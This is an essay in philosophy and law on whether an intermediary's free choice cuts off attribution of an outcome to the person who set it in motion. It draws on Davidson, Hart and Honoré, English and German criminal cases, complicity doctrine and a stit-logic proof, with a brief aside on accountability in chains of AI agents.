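# Whether an Intermediary's Own Agency Breaks Attribution of an Outcome to the First Agent

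## Three questions about an outcome that runs through another agent

Philosophy of action, ethics and law all face the problem of attributing an outcome that one agent intends but that comes about through another agent's choices. For example, a manager gives an instruction and an employee works out how to follow it, a man pays a killer, or a user types a request and a program picks the steps. The first agent is the one whose intention starts the chain of events, and the intermediary is the one through whom the chain passes. People disagree about how much of the result still belongs to the first agent, partly because "belongs" can mean more than one thing.

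A parcel is enough to show this. Ann asks a courier to take one to a colleague across town. She leaves the route to him, and he looks at the traffic and decides on the road by the river. The parcel arrives. About its arrival one might claim any of the following:

- Ann did it. She got the parcel to her colleague, although it was the courier who drove the van. This is an attribution of action.
- Ann caused it. Had she not asked, the parcel would still be lying in her office. This is an attribution of outcome.
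- Ann answers for it. If the colleague wants to know why there is a box on his desk, she is the one who owes him an explanation. This is an attribution of responsibility.

### How the claims come apart

Suppose the van clips a parked car on the river road. Ann's request passes the lawyers' "but-for" test of causation, because without it the van would have been elsewhere. Yet nobody would say that Ann hit the car, and few would expect her to pay for the damage. The philosopher Sara Bernstein gives another example in *Deviant Causation and the Law* (2018). The owner of a fairground lets the tracks of a rollercoaster rust away. A child notices, runs off to tell someone, trips and dies. The owner's neglect caused the death, but he is not legally responsible for it, because nobody could have foreseen that the child would die in that way.

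A person can also do something without being responsible for it. In *Hart and Feinberg on Responsibility*, the legal philosopher John Gardner (2008) holds that being responsible is basically being able to explain oneself as a rational being. The explanation can be a justification (there were good enough reasons for the act) or an excuse (there were not, but there was good reason to be so frightened or angry that one acted that way). Blame and punishment come later, if at all. Gardner imagines a man who has checked his front door twenty times and still goes back for another look. The checking is plainly his own action, but his reason for it is an imagined fact about the door rather than a real one, so Gardner does not think he is responsible for it.

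A person can also answer for what others do. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart distinguished four senses of "responsible", which *Hart on Responsibility* lists as role, cause, liability and capacity. He illustrated them with a drunken sea captain who was responsible for the safety of everyone aboard, which was a duty of his post, and for the loss of the ship, which he caused. If a sober captain had been asleep while the mate put the ship on the rocks, he would still have had to answer for the passengers' safety.

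Another of Gardner's examples shows most clearly what an intermediary's agency adds to a chain. A hits B, and B knocks C over. In one version, B simply falls and C is in the way; any heavy object in B's place would have done the same. In the other, the blow provokes B, who mistakes C for A and knocks C down. Only in the second version does B have reasons he could give for knocking C over. (Gardner allows that if B could have done something to save C, such as shout a warning, one can still ask the falling B why he did not do it.) Gardner is concerned here with B. That B has something to answer for does not by itself reduce what A must answer for, since two people can each owe an explanation of one injury. Much of the later dispute is about whether B's share reduces A's.

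### What makes a movement an action

Deciding when Ann did something requires an account of action, and the most widely held is the causal theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* gives a rough version, on which something is an intentional action if the right mental states and events cause it in the right way. The right states are desires, beliefs and intentions that make sense of the behaviour from the agent's own point of view. Suppose a man at an auction raises his hand because he wants a lamp and believes that raising a hand is how one bids. His desire and belief cause the movement and also explain its point. If a spasm lifts his arm instead, he may want the lamp just as much, but the desire did not cause the movement. Defenders like the theory's simplicity, since it treats an action as an event with a certain causal history and needs no special power by which agents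 start things from nothing.

Philosophers who work with this theory distinguish basic actions, which one does not do by doing something else, from non-basic ones. Raising a hand is basic. Bidding for the lamp is non-basic, because the man bids by raising his hand. Most of what people do is non-basic, and it can include effects far from the body. Someone flicks a switch, turns on the light, illuminates the room and, without knowing it, alerts a burglar. Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson counted this as one action under four descriptions, while Alvin Goldman counted four actions. On either count, alerting the burglar is something the person did, though not intentionally. If the burglar then thinks it over and leaves by the window, it is much less clear that the person at the switch made him leave.

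The words "in the right way" cause the trouble. Davidson showed why in 1973 with the example of a climber holding another man on a rope. The climber wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and knows that loosening his hold would achieve this. The thought so unnerves him that his grip loosens, and the other man falls. The case meets every condition of the simple version of the theory, since a desire and a belief cause a movement that fits them. Yet the climber did not let go intentionally, and on the usual reading he did not act at all.

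Philosophers call such cases causal deviance, meaning that an intention or desire causes what it aimed at, but in a way that keeps the result from counting as intentional. The climber's case is basic deviance, because the fault lies between his mind and the movement of his hands. In Roderick Chisholm's example, the fault comes later. A nephew means to kill his uncle for the inheritance. While driving to the uncle's house, he accidentally runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. The nephew clearly acted, since he was steering and pressing the pedals as he meant to. The fault lies between those movements and the death, which makes the deviance non-basic.

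Philosophers have not agreed on a definition of the right way. Davidson despaired of finding one and settled for a theory that gives only necessary conditions, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports. Goldman thought the question was one for empirical science, and others have continued to propose definitions. This is a problem for chains with an intermediary, because defenders of the causal theory have no agreed definition for deciding whether a route through another person's decision counts as the right way.

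### Where the intermediary stands

A causal chain can go wrong between the first agent's intention and bodily movement, or between that movement and a later outcome, and an intermediary can stand in either place. An intermediary comes before the movement only in strange cases, as when a neurophysiologist reads an intention off a patient's brain and stimulates the nerves that move the patient's limb. A note in Jesús Aguilar's paper *Agential Systems and Basic Causal Deviance* distinguishes these cases, where someone else's action helps to produce the first agent's basic action, from ordinary dealings between people, where the chain starts with one person's basic action and ends with another's. Aguilar adds that causal theorists already accept chains that pass through actions as readily as chains that pass through wires and nerves. So they need some other reason to say that a person in the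 chain breaks it.

Employees, accomplices and programs nearly always act after the first agent's own bodily movement. People direct others by speaking, writing, nodding, paying or typing, all of which they do with their own bodies. Ann has finished asking before the courier starts to think about traffic, and someone who hands an accomplice a gun has finished moving his hand before the accomplice fires. The first agent in such a case has therefore certainly done something, whereas the neurophysiologist's patient may not have. The only doubt is how much of what followed also counts as the first agent's doing, beyond the asking or the handing over.

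Software can lengthen the chain between a user and an outcome, but who caused the outcome and who must answer for it are still separate questions. *Auditable Agents* (2026) describes a typical chain as running from a user to an AI agent, then to a skill the agent calls on, a tool and an outside service. In its example, one agent delegates a task to another, which uses a third party's skill to call a service that returns sensitive data. The log shows the call and the agent that made it, but not the agent that began the task. A better log would identify that agent, but it would not settle who has to answer for the data. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) proposes to settle that by contract. Since a user can hardly audit a delegate several steps away, an agent at certain points in the chain would have to either accept full liability for everything downstream or stop and ask the user for fresh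 authority. If the agent accepts, someone other than the user answers for the outcome, though the user is still one of its causes.

### A missed shot

In Bernstein's main example, an intermediary acts after the first agent's movement, and the outcome does not come about as planned. An agency sends Assassin A to kill a victim. A fires and misses. The noise wakes Assassin B, whom a different agency has sent to kill the same victim, and B shoots the victim dead. If A had not fired, B would not have fired either, and the victim would have lived.

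Bernstein thinks that A is guilty only of an attempt, and most readers will probably agree with her, but it is hard to say why. A meant to kill and acted on that intention, and the victim would not have died but for his shot. In many American states, a person commits an attempt by taking a "substantial step" towards a crime with the intent to commit it, and the completed crime usually differs from the attempt in that the intended result occurs. Here the victim died as A intended, so this looks like murder.

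When a death comes about by a route the gunman did not plan, that is enough to put its attribution to him in doubt, even without a second person who, like B, makes his own decision to shoot. In one of Bernstein's versions, the shot misses and startles a herd of water buffalo, which trample the victim to death. In another, the bullet strikes a boulder, which rolls down and crushes the victim. Both chains are deviant, like the one through B, although only the gunman decides anything in them.

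Another question is how far the chain of events may depart from the agent's plan. When a bullet aimed at a woman ricochets off a slab of marble and kills her, Bernstein is inclined to hold the shooter accountable for her death, although the shooter did not plan the ricochet. Similarity to the plan does not settle the question either. A wanted a death by gunshot and got one, which matches his plan much more closely than a death by stampede would, yet he still seems guilty only of an attempt. Bernstein doubts that anyone could write a principled measure of divergence into law.

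She also considers the shortcut of saying that A caused B to shoot, and B caused the death, but A did not thereby cause the death. If causation never passed along a chain, the accomplice who hands over the gun would have contributed nothing to the killing. If it failed to pass along only in deviant chains, one would first need a way to tell which chains are deviant, and nobody has found one. Her account of the law is somewhat thin here, since courts do not convict on the but-for test alone. A lawyer would probably invoke the rule, classically stated in 1959, that a second person's free act breaks the causal chain from the first person's act. That rule would handle the two assassins but not the buffalo or the boulder.

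The missed shot offers two possible reasons for letting A off, the departure from A's plan and B's decision, so the story alone cannot show whether the decision matters. To test that, we can remove the departure by supposing that A knows B is asleep in the next room with orders to kill, and fires into the air to wake him. The noise, the waking and the fatal shot are the same as before, but A now expects each of them. On Bernstein's diagnosis this should make a difference, because she attributes the difference between A's shot and B's to what A expected to follow and finds no deeper physical difference between them. The only remaining reason to let A off is B's choice to shoot, so if the death still cannot be attributed to A, that is because B is an agent. Ann and her courier are a peaceful case of the same kind, since the parcel arrived as she intended and she left only the choice of road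 to him.

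## From 1959: the legal rule that a free act by a second person cuts off the first

In the altered story of the two assassins, most English lawyers would deny that A caused the death by waking B. They would rely on a rule from *Causation in the Law*, the 1959 book by H. L. A. Hart and the Oxford legal scholar Tony Honoré. Under this rule, "the free, deliberate, and informed intervention of a second person" normally relieves the first person of criminal responsibility, provided the second is taking advantage of the situation and the two are not acting in concert. Lawyers call such an act a voluntary intervention or *novus actus interveniens*. B knew what he was doing and was not working with A, so a court would attribute the death to B and not to A.

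### The argument from ordinary speech

Hart and Honoré thought that judges had taken this rule from the way people ordinarily talk about causes. A forest fire needs both oxygen and a lighted match, but people ordinarily call the match the cause and the oxygen a mere condition. According to the essay *Causation Outside the Law*, Hart and Honoré held that this distinction is often a matter of fact, not legal policy.

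Their plainest case of causing is a person handling an object, such as pushing a stone over a cliff. According to *Causing Things and Doing Things*, they took direct handling as the central case and extended the idea to less direct ones by analogy. They thought this extension had a limit, which they illustrated with a fire. A throws a lighted cigarette into some bracken. If a breeze fans the flames and the forest burns down, A caused the forest fire. Suppose instead that the flames are about to die when B, a stranger to A, deliberately pours petrol on them. Then B caused the forest fire and A did not, even if A had wanted the forest to burn.

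On this account, people who trace an event back to its causes hope to find a free act, and they stop when they reach one. Someone who asks why a man died will go from his failing heart to the arsenic in his blood, and then to the wife who put it in his soup. Few would go on to say that the neighbour who told her about her husband's affair caused his death.

The neighbour did influence the wife. Hart and Honoré treated this kind of influence, which includes advising, tempting, persuading and inducing, as a separate class. The person influenced understands what the other has said or done and takes it as at least part of her reason for acting. So one can say that the wife acted because of the neighbour's news without believing in any general rule about how wives respond to such news, whereas to say that the cigarette lit the bracken, one has to believe that dry bracken generally catches fire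 that way. The criminal lawyer Glanville Williams drew a similar contrast, writing that urging someone to do something, however hard, does not cause them to do it as a stove causes a kettle to boil. The House of Lords later adopted the passage, which the blog post *Causing trouble* (2007) reproduces.

Richard Wright (2024), in *The Nightmare and the Noble Dream*, finds the whole project puzzling. He calls the principles "allegedly" causal and points out that Hart was at the same time defending a strict legal positivism, the theory that law and morality have no necessary connection. Wright's worry is easiest to see in the exceptions to the rule. If a judge has to decide whether it was fair to expect the intermediary to act otherwise before she can say who caused a death, she is making a moral judgement, even if she calls it a causal one.

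### When the intermediary's act is not free

A free act, for this purpose, has to be more than intentional. A bank clerk who opens the safe with a gun at his head opens it intentionally, but no court would treat his act as breaking the chain between the robber and the loss. Hart and Honoré, and the courts after them, make exceptions for an intermediary who:

- acts by mistake or because someone has deceived him, like a nurse who injects a poison that she takes for medicine;
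- acts under duress, like the bank clerk;
- does what the law requires of him, like an officer who tries to stop a crime;
- defends himself or tries to escape from danger;
- lacks the capacity to choose responsibly, because he is a small child, for instance, or severely ill.

An unfree act can still break the chain if nobody could reasonably have foreseen it. In *R v Roberts* (1971), a young woman jumped from a moving car when the driver tried to pull off her coat. The driver was guilty of injuring her because a reasonable person could have foreseen her reaction. A reaction the court would call "daft" would have broken the chain. By contrast, a third party's free, deliberate and informed act breaks the chain whether or not anyone could have foreseen it, according to a textbook summary that the Court of Appeal found helpful in *R v Wallace* (2018).

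The closest decided case to the altered assassin story is probably *R v Latif* (1996). A dealer called Shahzad gave heroin in Pakistan to a man he thought would get it into Britain. The man was an informer, and a British customs officer took the drugs to London. Although the heroin reached Britain as Shahzad had wanted, the House of Lords held that he had only attempted to evade the ban on importing it, because the customs officers had brought it in freely and for their own purposes.

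*R v Kennedy (No 2)* (2007) is the leading modern case. On 10 September 1996, in the hostel where Simon Kennedy lived, Marco Bosque asked him for something to make him sleep. Kennedy prepared a dose of heroin and handed him the syringe. Bosque injected himself and died soon afterwards. A jury convicted Kennedy of unlawful act manslaughter, which requires an unlawful and dangerous act that causes the death. Supplying heroin is unlawful, but the supply by itself had not harmed Bosque. The prosecution therefore argued that Kennedy had administered the drug by preparing the syringe and handing it over for immediate use.

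The House of Lords rejected the argument and quashed the conviction. Lord Bingham reasoned that the criminal law generally treats informed adults of sound mind as able to make their own decisions. Bosque knowingly chose to inject himself, so "it was his act." When a fully informed and responsible adult injects himself, the supplier is never guilty of manslaughter on this ground. The judges also overruled a case in which the defendant had held a belt tight around the user's arm during the injection. It did not matter that Bosque had asked for the drug, which made his using it entirely predictable.

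In *R v Pagett* (1983), shots fired by police did not cut off David Pagett's responsibility for a death. Pagett had abducted Gail Kinchen, a sixteen-year-old who was pregnant by him and had left him. According to the Court of Appeal's judgment, armed police followed him to a block of flats, where he came out on to an unlit staircase holding Kinchen in front of him and fired his shotgun up the stairs. Two officers fired back instinctively, without taking particular aim, and three of their bullets hit Kinchen, who died. The officers could hardly see and did not know that he was using her as a shield. The jury convicted Pagett of manslaughter, and the Court of Appeal upheld the conviction.

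Lord Justice Goff relied on Hart and Honoré's own exceptions. He reasoned that a reasonable act of self-defence against the defendant's attack does not break the chain of causation, even if it kills a third person. Nor does an act done in the execution of a legal duty. He called the officers' act of self-defence "involuntary", which is a strange word for it, since they controlled their movements, had reasons for firing and could have stated them afterwards. They lacked only a reasonable alternative, and that was because of Pagett. Here I think Wright's suspicion is justified, because whether the officers had a reasonable alternative depends on what one may fairly ask of a policeman under fire in the dark, which physical evidence cannot settle.

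*Wallace* shows how far this reasoning can extend. Berlinah Wallace threw sulphuric acid over her former partner, Mark van Dongen, leaving him paralysed, disfigured and in constant pain. More than a year later he asked doctors in Belgium to end his life, and they lawfully did so after a waiting period of just over thirty days. The trial judge withdrew the murder charge from the jury. She thought that respect for people's autonomy required her to treat his choice and the doctors' act as breaking the causal link between the attack and the death. The Court of Appeal disagreed. It held that van Dongen's request was a direct response to his injuries, and that a jury could find it was not the "free and unfettered volition" that the rule presupposes. It made no difference that Belgian law entitled the doctors to refuse. The court also found it odd that, on the trial judge's view, an attacker might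 be responsible for the death of a victim who could still kill himself but not for the death of one she had paralysed.

The court ordered a new trial, and the second jury acquitted Wallace of murder and convicted her of the acid attack. Nobody had disputed the main facts, but the judges disagreed about whether a choice made in such misery was free. The Court of Appeal acknowledged that policy and value judgements affect decisions about causation.

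### Complicity

Courts convict a man who hires a killer as an accomplice, although the rule alone would let him escape punishment for the killing. The American criminal lawyer Sanford Kadish gave the best-known account of how the rule and accomplice liability fit together, in *Complicity, Cause and Blame* (1985). *Accomplice Liability* (Capps 2020), a philosophy dissertation, explains Kadish's point with a theft. Alice distracts Violet while Peter, whom Alice has paid, moves Violet's wallet into Alice's bag. On Kadish's account, Alice's part in causing the loss does not make the theft hers, because Peter's voluntary act is the last link in the chain. The theft is Peter's alone, and Alice is guilty of it because she helped and encouraged him.

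Williams thought the law of accomplices arose from this rule. Lawyers needed the idea of an accessory because they did not regard the instigator as causing the crime. If they had, every instigator would have been a principal. He called this an irrefragable argument for the rule, but it seems to me weaker than that. It explains why a legal system that has the rule also needs a law of accomplices, but someone who doubts the rule will reply that the system could do without both.

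An accomplice's guilt derives from the principal's, so there must be a crime for her to share in. If Peter changes his mind, Alice is not guilty of theft, though she may be guilty of conspiring to steal. Kennedy benefited from the same principle. As *Causing trouble* points out, Bosque committed no offence by injecting himself, so Kennedy could not be his accomplice. The result might have been different in a country where using heroin is a crime.

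An accomplice's help also need not be decisive. In *State ex rel. Attorney General v. Tally*, an Alabama case of 1894, several men were pursuing another man to kill him. Judge Tally, a relative of theirs by marriage, learned that someone had telegraphed a warning to the victim, and he wired the operator not to deliver it. The men killed the victim. The court held that Tally's help was enough for complicity even if the men would probably have succeeded without it, and even though they knew nothing of it. The assassin who fires into the air likewise helps B commit murder, by waking B at the right moment with the aim of getting the victim killed. A court could not easily convict him as the person who killed the victim, but in England and most of the United States he would still be convicted of murder.

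This arrangement leaves a gap when the helper does not want the crime to happen. Some American states, such as Missouri, require that an accomplice intend to promote the crime, while others, such as Washington, require only that she know she is promoting it. A person who lends his gun to a violent friend, aware of the risk but hoping no crime follows, may meet neither test. If the friend's free act breaks the causal chain, the lender has not caused the shooting either. In a later article, Kadish asked whether reckless help of this kind could ever be an acceptable basis for criminal liability, a question that would hardly arise if the lender counted as a cause of the shooting.

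Capps doubts the whole division. If Peter programmed a drone to take the wallet, he would have committed theft, although he never touched it. Capps asks why Alice did not also commit theft by paying Peter. Defenders of the rule answer that Peter, unlike the drone, chooses to act. (Since 2025 some legislators have begun to deal separately with defendants who plead that an AI system acted autonomously.) Capps grants the difference but does not see why it should decide who committed the crime. When Elizabeth Anscombe accused President Truman of committing massacres at Hiroshima and Nagasaki, her critics denied that the bombings were massacres. Capps knows of nobody who seriously argued that they were massacres but that the pilots, not Truman, had committed them.

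The example is a bigger problem for Hart and Honoré than for most writers, because their case rests on ordinary speech. But it does not show that ordinary speech is wholly against them. People say that Truman bombed Hiroshima, but they do not say that he released the bomb. Whether a person can do something through someone else seems to depend partly on the verb used to describe it.

### Innocent agents

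When the intermediary's act is not free, however, courts treat the intermediary as an innocent agent, meaning an instrument of the first agent, who then counts as having committed the crime herself. In the English case *R v Michael* (1840), a mother who wanted her baby dead gave the baby's nurse a bottle of laudanum, an opium preparation, and told her it was medicine. The nurse saw no need for it and left it on the mantelpiece, where her five-year-old son later found it and gave the baby a fatal dose. The judges upheld the mother's murder conviction.

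Had the nurse given the dose, the case would have been simple, because she had been deceived about what was in the bottle and would have been the mother's blameless instrument. Instead, the boy, who had no part in the mother's plan, picked up the bottle of his own accord. In Bernstein's stories, a departure from the plan was enough to put the attribution of a death in doubt. Here events departed from the plan twice, and one of the people involved decided to act on his own, yet the judges still attributed the death to the mother. They seem to have cared only that nobody between the mother and the death understood what the bottle contained.

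The doctrine is limited by the definitions of crimes. Some crimes can be committed only in person, just as some verbs apply only to someone who acts in person. Suppose a woman convinces a married man that his wife is dead, and he marries again. He is innocent of bigamy, or at least has a defence. But it would be strange to convict the woman of committing bigamy through him, since she has not married anybody.

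### The perpetrator behind the perpetrator

English and American lawyers distinguish free agents, who break the chain of causation, from innocent agents, who do not. German courts also recognise a *Täter hinter dem Täter*, or perpetrator behind the perpetrator. Under section 25 of the German Criminal Code, a person can commit an offence "through another", which normally means through someone who is deceived, coerced or incapable. But German courts sometimes convict the person in the background as a perpetrator even though the one who acted is also fully liable.

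The Federal Court of Justice did this in 1988 in the "Cat King" case. Two people had persuaded a gullible policeman that an evil being of that name would kill millions unless he sacrificed a woman to it. He stabbed her in her flower shop, and she survived. He was guilty of attempted murder because he knew he was trying to kill a human being, and even if he believed that saving millions made it lawful, he could have seen that it did not. The court held that the two who had manipulated him were guilty of the same crime as perpetrators, not merely as instigators.

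The Berlin Wall case involved no such delusion. In 1994 the court ruled on three former members of East Germany's National Defence Council, which had been responsible for the border regime under which guards shot people trying to escape. The trial court had treated two of them as instigators and one as a helper. The court held instead that all three had committed the killings through the guards, even though the guards were themselves criminally liable. It drew on a theory that the criminal lawyer Claus Roxin had published in 1963, soon after the trial of Adolf Eichmann. Roxin argued that someone who commands an organisation operating outside the law controls what its members do, because if one refuses an order, another will carry it out.

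The border guards do not fit that picture perfectly. If the only soldier with a clear view of a fugitive chose to miss, there might be nobody else to fire. But over the years the council could count on enough guards to obey, and its members relied on that.

German lawyers can accept a free intermediary between a perpetrator and a death because they ask who had control of the act (*Tatherrschaft*), and two people at different points of a chain can both have it. Causation is not in dispute, since a German court treats any necessary condition of a result as a cause of it, and an instigator therefore causes the crime too. The distinction between perpetrator and instigator has little effect on the sentence, because both face the same range of punishment, but it determines whether the court says that the politicians killed the fugitives or that they got the guards to do it.

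### Feinberg's objection and the reply

In Roxin's theory, much depends on how reliably the intermediary will act. The American philosopher Joel Feinberg made a similar point about causation generally, against Hart and Honoré, in "Causing Voluntary Actions" (1966). He argued that people do cause one another's voluntary acts, and say that they do. An employer who doubles the pay for night work causes more people to volunteer for it, though none of them is under any pressure. Feinberg also held that the more expectable an act is, the less it breaks the causal chain, whether or not it is voluntary.

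This suggests another reading of the fire in the bracken. Strangers do not normally pour petrol on dying flames, so B's act is surprising as well as free, and perhaps the surprise is why people discount the cigarette as a cause. To separate surprise from freedom, suppose that A throws his cigarette down at a festival where he knows the crowd feeds every fire it finds. The crowd acts as freely as B did. Many people would now be willing to say that A caused the forest fire, or at least was one of its causes.

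Some judges have moved in Feinberg's direction. In *R v Maybin* (2012), which the English judges discuss in *Wallace*, two brothers punched a man unconscious in a bar, and a bouncer then hit him in the head. The man died, and the doctors could not say which blows killed him. The Supreme Court of Canada held that the brothers could still have caused the death. It was enough that they could have foreseen the general nature of what followed, even if nobody could have predicted the bouncer's particular attack. The court treated the independence of the bouncer's act as a useful consideration but not a test in its own right.

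Defenders of Hart and Honoré can reply that what people expect of an intermediary affects what the first agent must answer for but doesn't settle who caused the harm. In *Stansbie v Troman* (1948), a decorator went out to buy wallpaper and left his customer's house unlocked, although she had asked him to close the door. A thief walked in and took her jewellery, and the decorator had to pay for it because he had failed to guard against thieves. Yet nobody would say that he stole the jewellery, and Hart and Honoré would say that he gave the thief an opportunity, not that he caused the theft.

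Kadish sets out a more ambitious defence, though Capps notes that Kadish does not vouch for it. On this view, however predictable a person's choice may be, we think he could have chosen otherwise. Earlier events did not make the choice inevitable, so they cannot have caused it in the way that a stove causes water to boil.

I do not think this reply succeeds as a claim about causes. Many causes do not make their effects inevitable. A cigarette thrown into damp bracken may not start a fire, but if it does, it is a cause of the fire. A and B can also both be causes of the same outcome. English judges accept this when the intermediary is a careless doctor. In *R v Cheshire* (1991), a man died from complications of his treatment two months after he was shot. The gunman was still guilty of murder because his act needed only to have contributed significantly to the death.

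The rule does better as a claim about action. Bosque injected himself, and no amount of foresight on Kennedy's part would have turned this into Kennedy's injecting him. The same holds for the thief and the decorator. As for responsibility, even English law does not let the first agent go merely because the intermediary chose, or it would have no accomplices. (Olle Blomberg (2023), in *How to Be Morally Responsible for Another's Free Intentional Action*, argues that the moral connection survives as well.)

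Even as a claim about action, the rule covers only intermediaries who act for themselves. Hart and Honoré restricted it to people who are not acting in concert, and elsewhere in the law, people can act through free intermediaries. A company director who authorises an assistant to sign a contract has made a contract, however freely the assistant signs. Ann's courier also chose his road freely, but he was carrying her parcel at her request. The 1959 rule does not settle whether she delivered it herself.

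## From 1971: whether one agent can bring about another's free action

Whether Ann delivered the parcel herself depends on how far one may stretch a description of what she did. Donald Davidson's 1971 essay "Agency" discusses such stretching, using Joel Feinberg's phrase "the accordion effect". Davidson thought one can describe a single movement narrowly or through its consequences, just as one can press an accordion together or pull it out. His main example is a queen who murders the king by pouring poison into his ear. She moved her hand, emptied the vial, and killed the king. As with the light switch that alerted the burglar, Davidson saw only one event here, the movement of her hand, and the descriptions differ only in how many of its effects they mention.

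He concluded that people never do more than move their bodies, and that "the rest is up to nature." (He counted standing still and making a decision as movements.) So the queen's killing of the king takes no longer than the movement of her hand. Once the vial is empty she has nothing left to do, although the king may still be alive.

The effect has to start from an intentional act. If an officer presses a button to order tea, and the button fires a torpedo that sinks a ship, the officer sank the ship, but not if a wave threw him against the button. Once there is an intentional movement, Davidson's rule is that an agent causes whatever his actions cause. Ann's request caused the parcel to arrive, so Ann caused it to arrive, and the rule makes no exception for the courier.

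### Jones, Smith and Clifford

In a footnote, Davidson considered a case in which Jones intentionally gets Smith to shoot Clifford dead, and Smith shoots intentionally. Davidson was certain that nobody would conclude that Jones shot Clifford, but he left open whether Jones killed him. As with Truman and the bomb, much depends on the verb. "Shoot" describes how the death came about, while "kill" means little more than that someone brought it about. Even so, several philosophers believe that nobody can kill through another person's intentional act. Blomberg mentions their view and raises a possible counterexample, that Stalin killed Trotsky even though Ramón Mercader used the ice axe.

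According to the same footnote, the rule faces a problem only if someone denies that Jones and Smith both caused the death and also believes that causation always passes along a chain. Davidson mentioned that one could avoid the problem by denying that causation passes along this particular chain. Bernstein's objection to a similar move applies here, since an accomplice who hands over a gun would then have contributed nothing to the killing. Blomberg thinks Davidson's suggestion is best read as a remark about how people use the word "cause".

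The causal theory of action, which identifies actions by the intentions that cause them, faces a related problem. Jones intends Smith to shoot, and his intention leads, through his words and Smith's decision, to the movement of Smith's finger. So the theory seems to make Smith's shot Jones's action as well. Hardly anyone would accept this. *Agential Systems and Basic Causal Deviance* quotes Myles Brand's claim that "no one can perform someone else's action."

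Jesús Aguilar answered the problem in a 2007 article by building on Davidson. Causation passes through Smith, but an action belongs to the person whose movement it is. Jones's action was to speak, and Smith's was to move his finger. One can describe Jones's speaking broadly enough to include the death, and say that he got Clifford killed, but this only redescribes the speaking and does not make Smith's movement Jones's action. Aguilar therefore did not need to deny that one person's action can cause another's, or to exclude such chains by stipulation. He traced the feeling that nobody can cause another's act to a need to recognise and preserve each agent's sphere of influence.

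This seems right about whose action the shot was. It also works for Goldman, who would count Jones's getting Clifford killed as a further action besides his speaking, since that action is still Jones's and the shot is still Smith's. But the accordion effect is less helpful on whether the intermediary's freedom matters. Once the queen has emptied the vial, the rest is up to nature, whereas once Jones has spoken, whether his words will count as causing a death depends on a decision Smith has not yet made. Davidson's rule treats Smith and the poison alike, but it includes no argument for doing so, and someone who thinks they differ will want one.

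Daniel Story rejects the separate spheres altogether. In *Essays Concerning the Social Dimensions of Human Agency*, he argues that people often carry out each other's intentions and adopt each other's reasons. If one person's intentions guide and sustain another's activity, then some of what the second person does belongs to both of them. On this view, Ann has some claim to the driving itself, because the courier is driving to carry out her purpose. But if Smith has his own grudge against Clifford and Jones has merely told him where Clifford lives, Smith is not acting on Jones's intention, even though he does what Jones wants.

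### Whether a free act can have a cause in someone else

Some philosophers would say that Jones's words could not have caused the shot at all if Smith shot freely. Carl Ginet, for example, argues that an action can be up to the agent and have no cause. Blomberg finds this hard to reconcile with ordinary life. When a stranger asks the way to the station and a passer-by tells him, the question surely helps bring about the answer.

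For readers who believe that a free choice cannot be inevitable, Blomberg adds a comparison. Somebody puts a deadly poison in a man's food, and a third person has the antidote. It is up to the third person whether the poisoning becomes a cause of death, but if he withholds the antidote and the man dies, the poisoner has still caused the death. In the same way, it can be up to a man who hears some news whether the news becomes a cause of what he does next. The cases are not quite parallel, because the poison will kill unless somebody stops it, whereas the news will lead to nothing unless the hearer acts. The comparison does show that an effect can depend on someone's free choice and still have an earlier cause.

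Davidson noticed a difference in wording that may explain some of the resistance. "The heat caused Samantha to return to Patna" suggests that she had little choice, while "The heat caused Samantha's return to Patna" does not. "Jones caused Smith to shoot" sounds as though Jones forced him, but one can say that Jones's words were among the causes of the shot without implying force. When Glanville Williams denied that urging causes an act as a stove causes a kettle to boil, he may have been denying only the kind of claim that suggests force.

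### A proof about simultaneous choices

A result in stit logic, the logic of "seeing to it that", looks like a proof that nobody can bring about another's free act. Nuel Belnap and others developed this logic, which has been prominent in philosophical logic since the 1980s.

In this logic, time is a tree that branches towards the future. A moment is a point in the tree, and a history is one complete course of events through the tree. At each moment every agent has a set of choices, each of which rules out some histories and leaves others open. An agent sees to it that *p* if the statement *p* is true on every history her choice leaves open, whatever the others choose. A statement is settled if it is true on every history through the moment. *Proof Theory and Decision Procedures for Deontic STIT Logics* (2024) gives the example that if it is settled that today is Tuesday, nobody has a choice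 that would make it another day.

Write [α]*p* for "α sees to it that *p*" and □*p* for "*p* is settled". Balbiani, Herzig and Troquard (2007), in *Alternative axiomatics and complexity of deliberative STIT theories*, showed that for any two agents α and β,

[α][β]*p* ↔ □*p*.

So α can see to it that β sees to it that *p* only if *p* was settled already. The proof takes a few lines:

1. Suppose α makes a choice, A, which guarantees that β sees to it that *p*.
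2. Take any history *h* through the moment. It lies within one of β's choices. Call that choice B.
3. α's choices and β's choices are independent, so A and B can occur together. Some history *h′* therefore lies within both.
4. Since *h′* lies within A, β sees to it that *p* on *h′*. On *h′* β chooses B, so *p* is true on every history within B, including *h*.
5. Since *h* could have been any history, *p* is true on all of them.

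In the other direction, a statement that is true on every history is also true on those that any given choice leaves open.

The proof can be shown on a grid in which α picks a row, β picks a column, and neither can remove any of the other's options. If β sees to it that *p*, then *p* is true all the way down β's column. For α to guarantee, by picking a row, that β sees to it that *p*, *p* must be true down every column that crosses that row. Every column does, so *p* is true in the whole grid.

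The result as it stands is odd because it uses a notion on which people can see to things that are settled. On a Tuesday, for example, everyone sees to it that it is Tuesday. Many logicians therefore prefer a stricter notion, the deliberative stit, which also requires that *p* was not settled. On this notion, α can never deliberatively see to it that β deliberatively sees to it that *p*, because *p* would have to be settled, by the proof, and also not settled, by the definition.

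The proof depends on step 3, which assumes independence. *Ceteris Paribus Structure in Logics of Game Forms* (2013) explains this as the condition that agents can never lose choices because of what other agents choose. Balbiani and colleagues point out that Brian Chellas, whose operator logicians adapted for this purpose, had not included the condition in his own version. The assumption is sensible for simultaneous choices, since neither person can react to the other. But a person who persuades, pays or provokes someone does it beforehand, so the proof does not apply. Citing the proof as evidence that free acts have no outside causes would assume most of the conclusion.

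The proof does not address influence over time, and it concerns only guarantees. Jones can make it 99 per cent likely that Smith will shoot without seeing to it that Smith shoots. Jones can also remove Smith's options in advance.

### Acting first

α cannot get round the proof simply by acting earlier than β. Suppose α acts today and β tomorrow, and that tomorrow β will be able to choose between making *p* true and leaving it false. Some history on which *p* is false then runs through tomorrow's moment. α's act today cannot have excluded that history, because in stit logic nobody can choose today between histories that divide only tomorrow. So α has not guaranteed that β will make *p* true. α could remove the alternative, for instance by locking β in a room, and so guarantee that β will be there tomorrow. But β would then not be seeing to it, in the deliberative sense, that he is there, because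 he would have no alternative.

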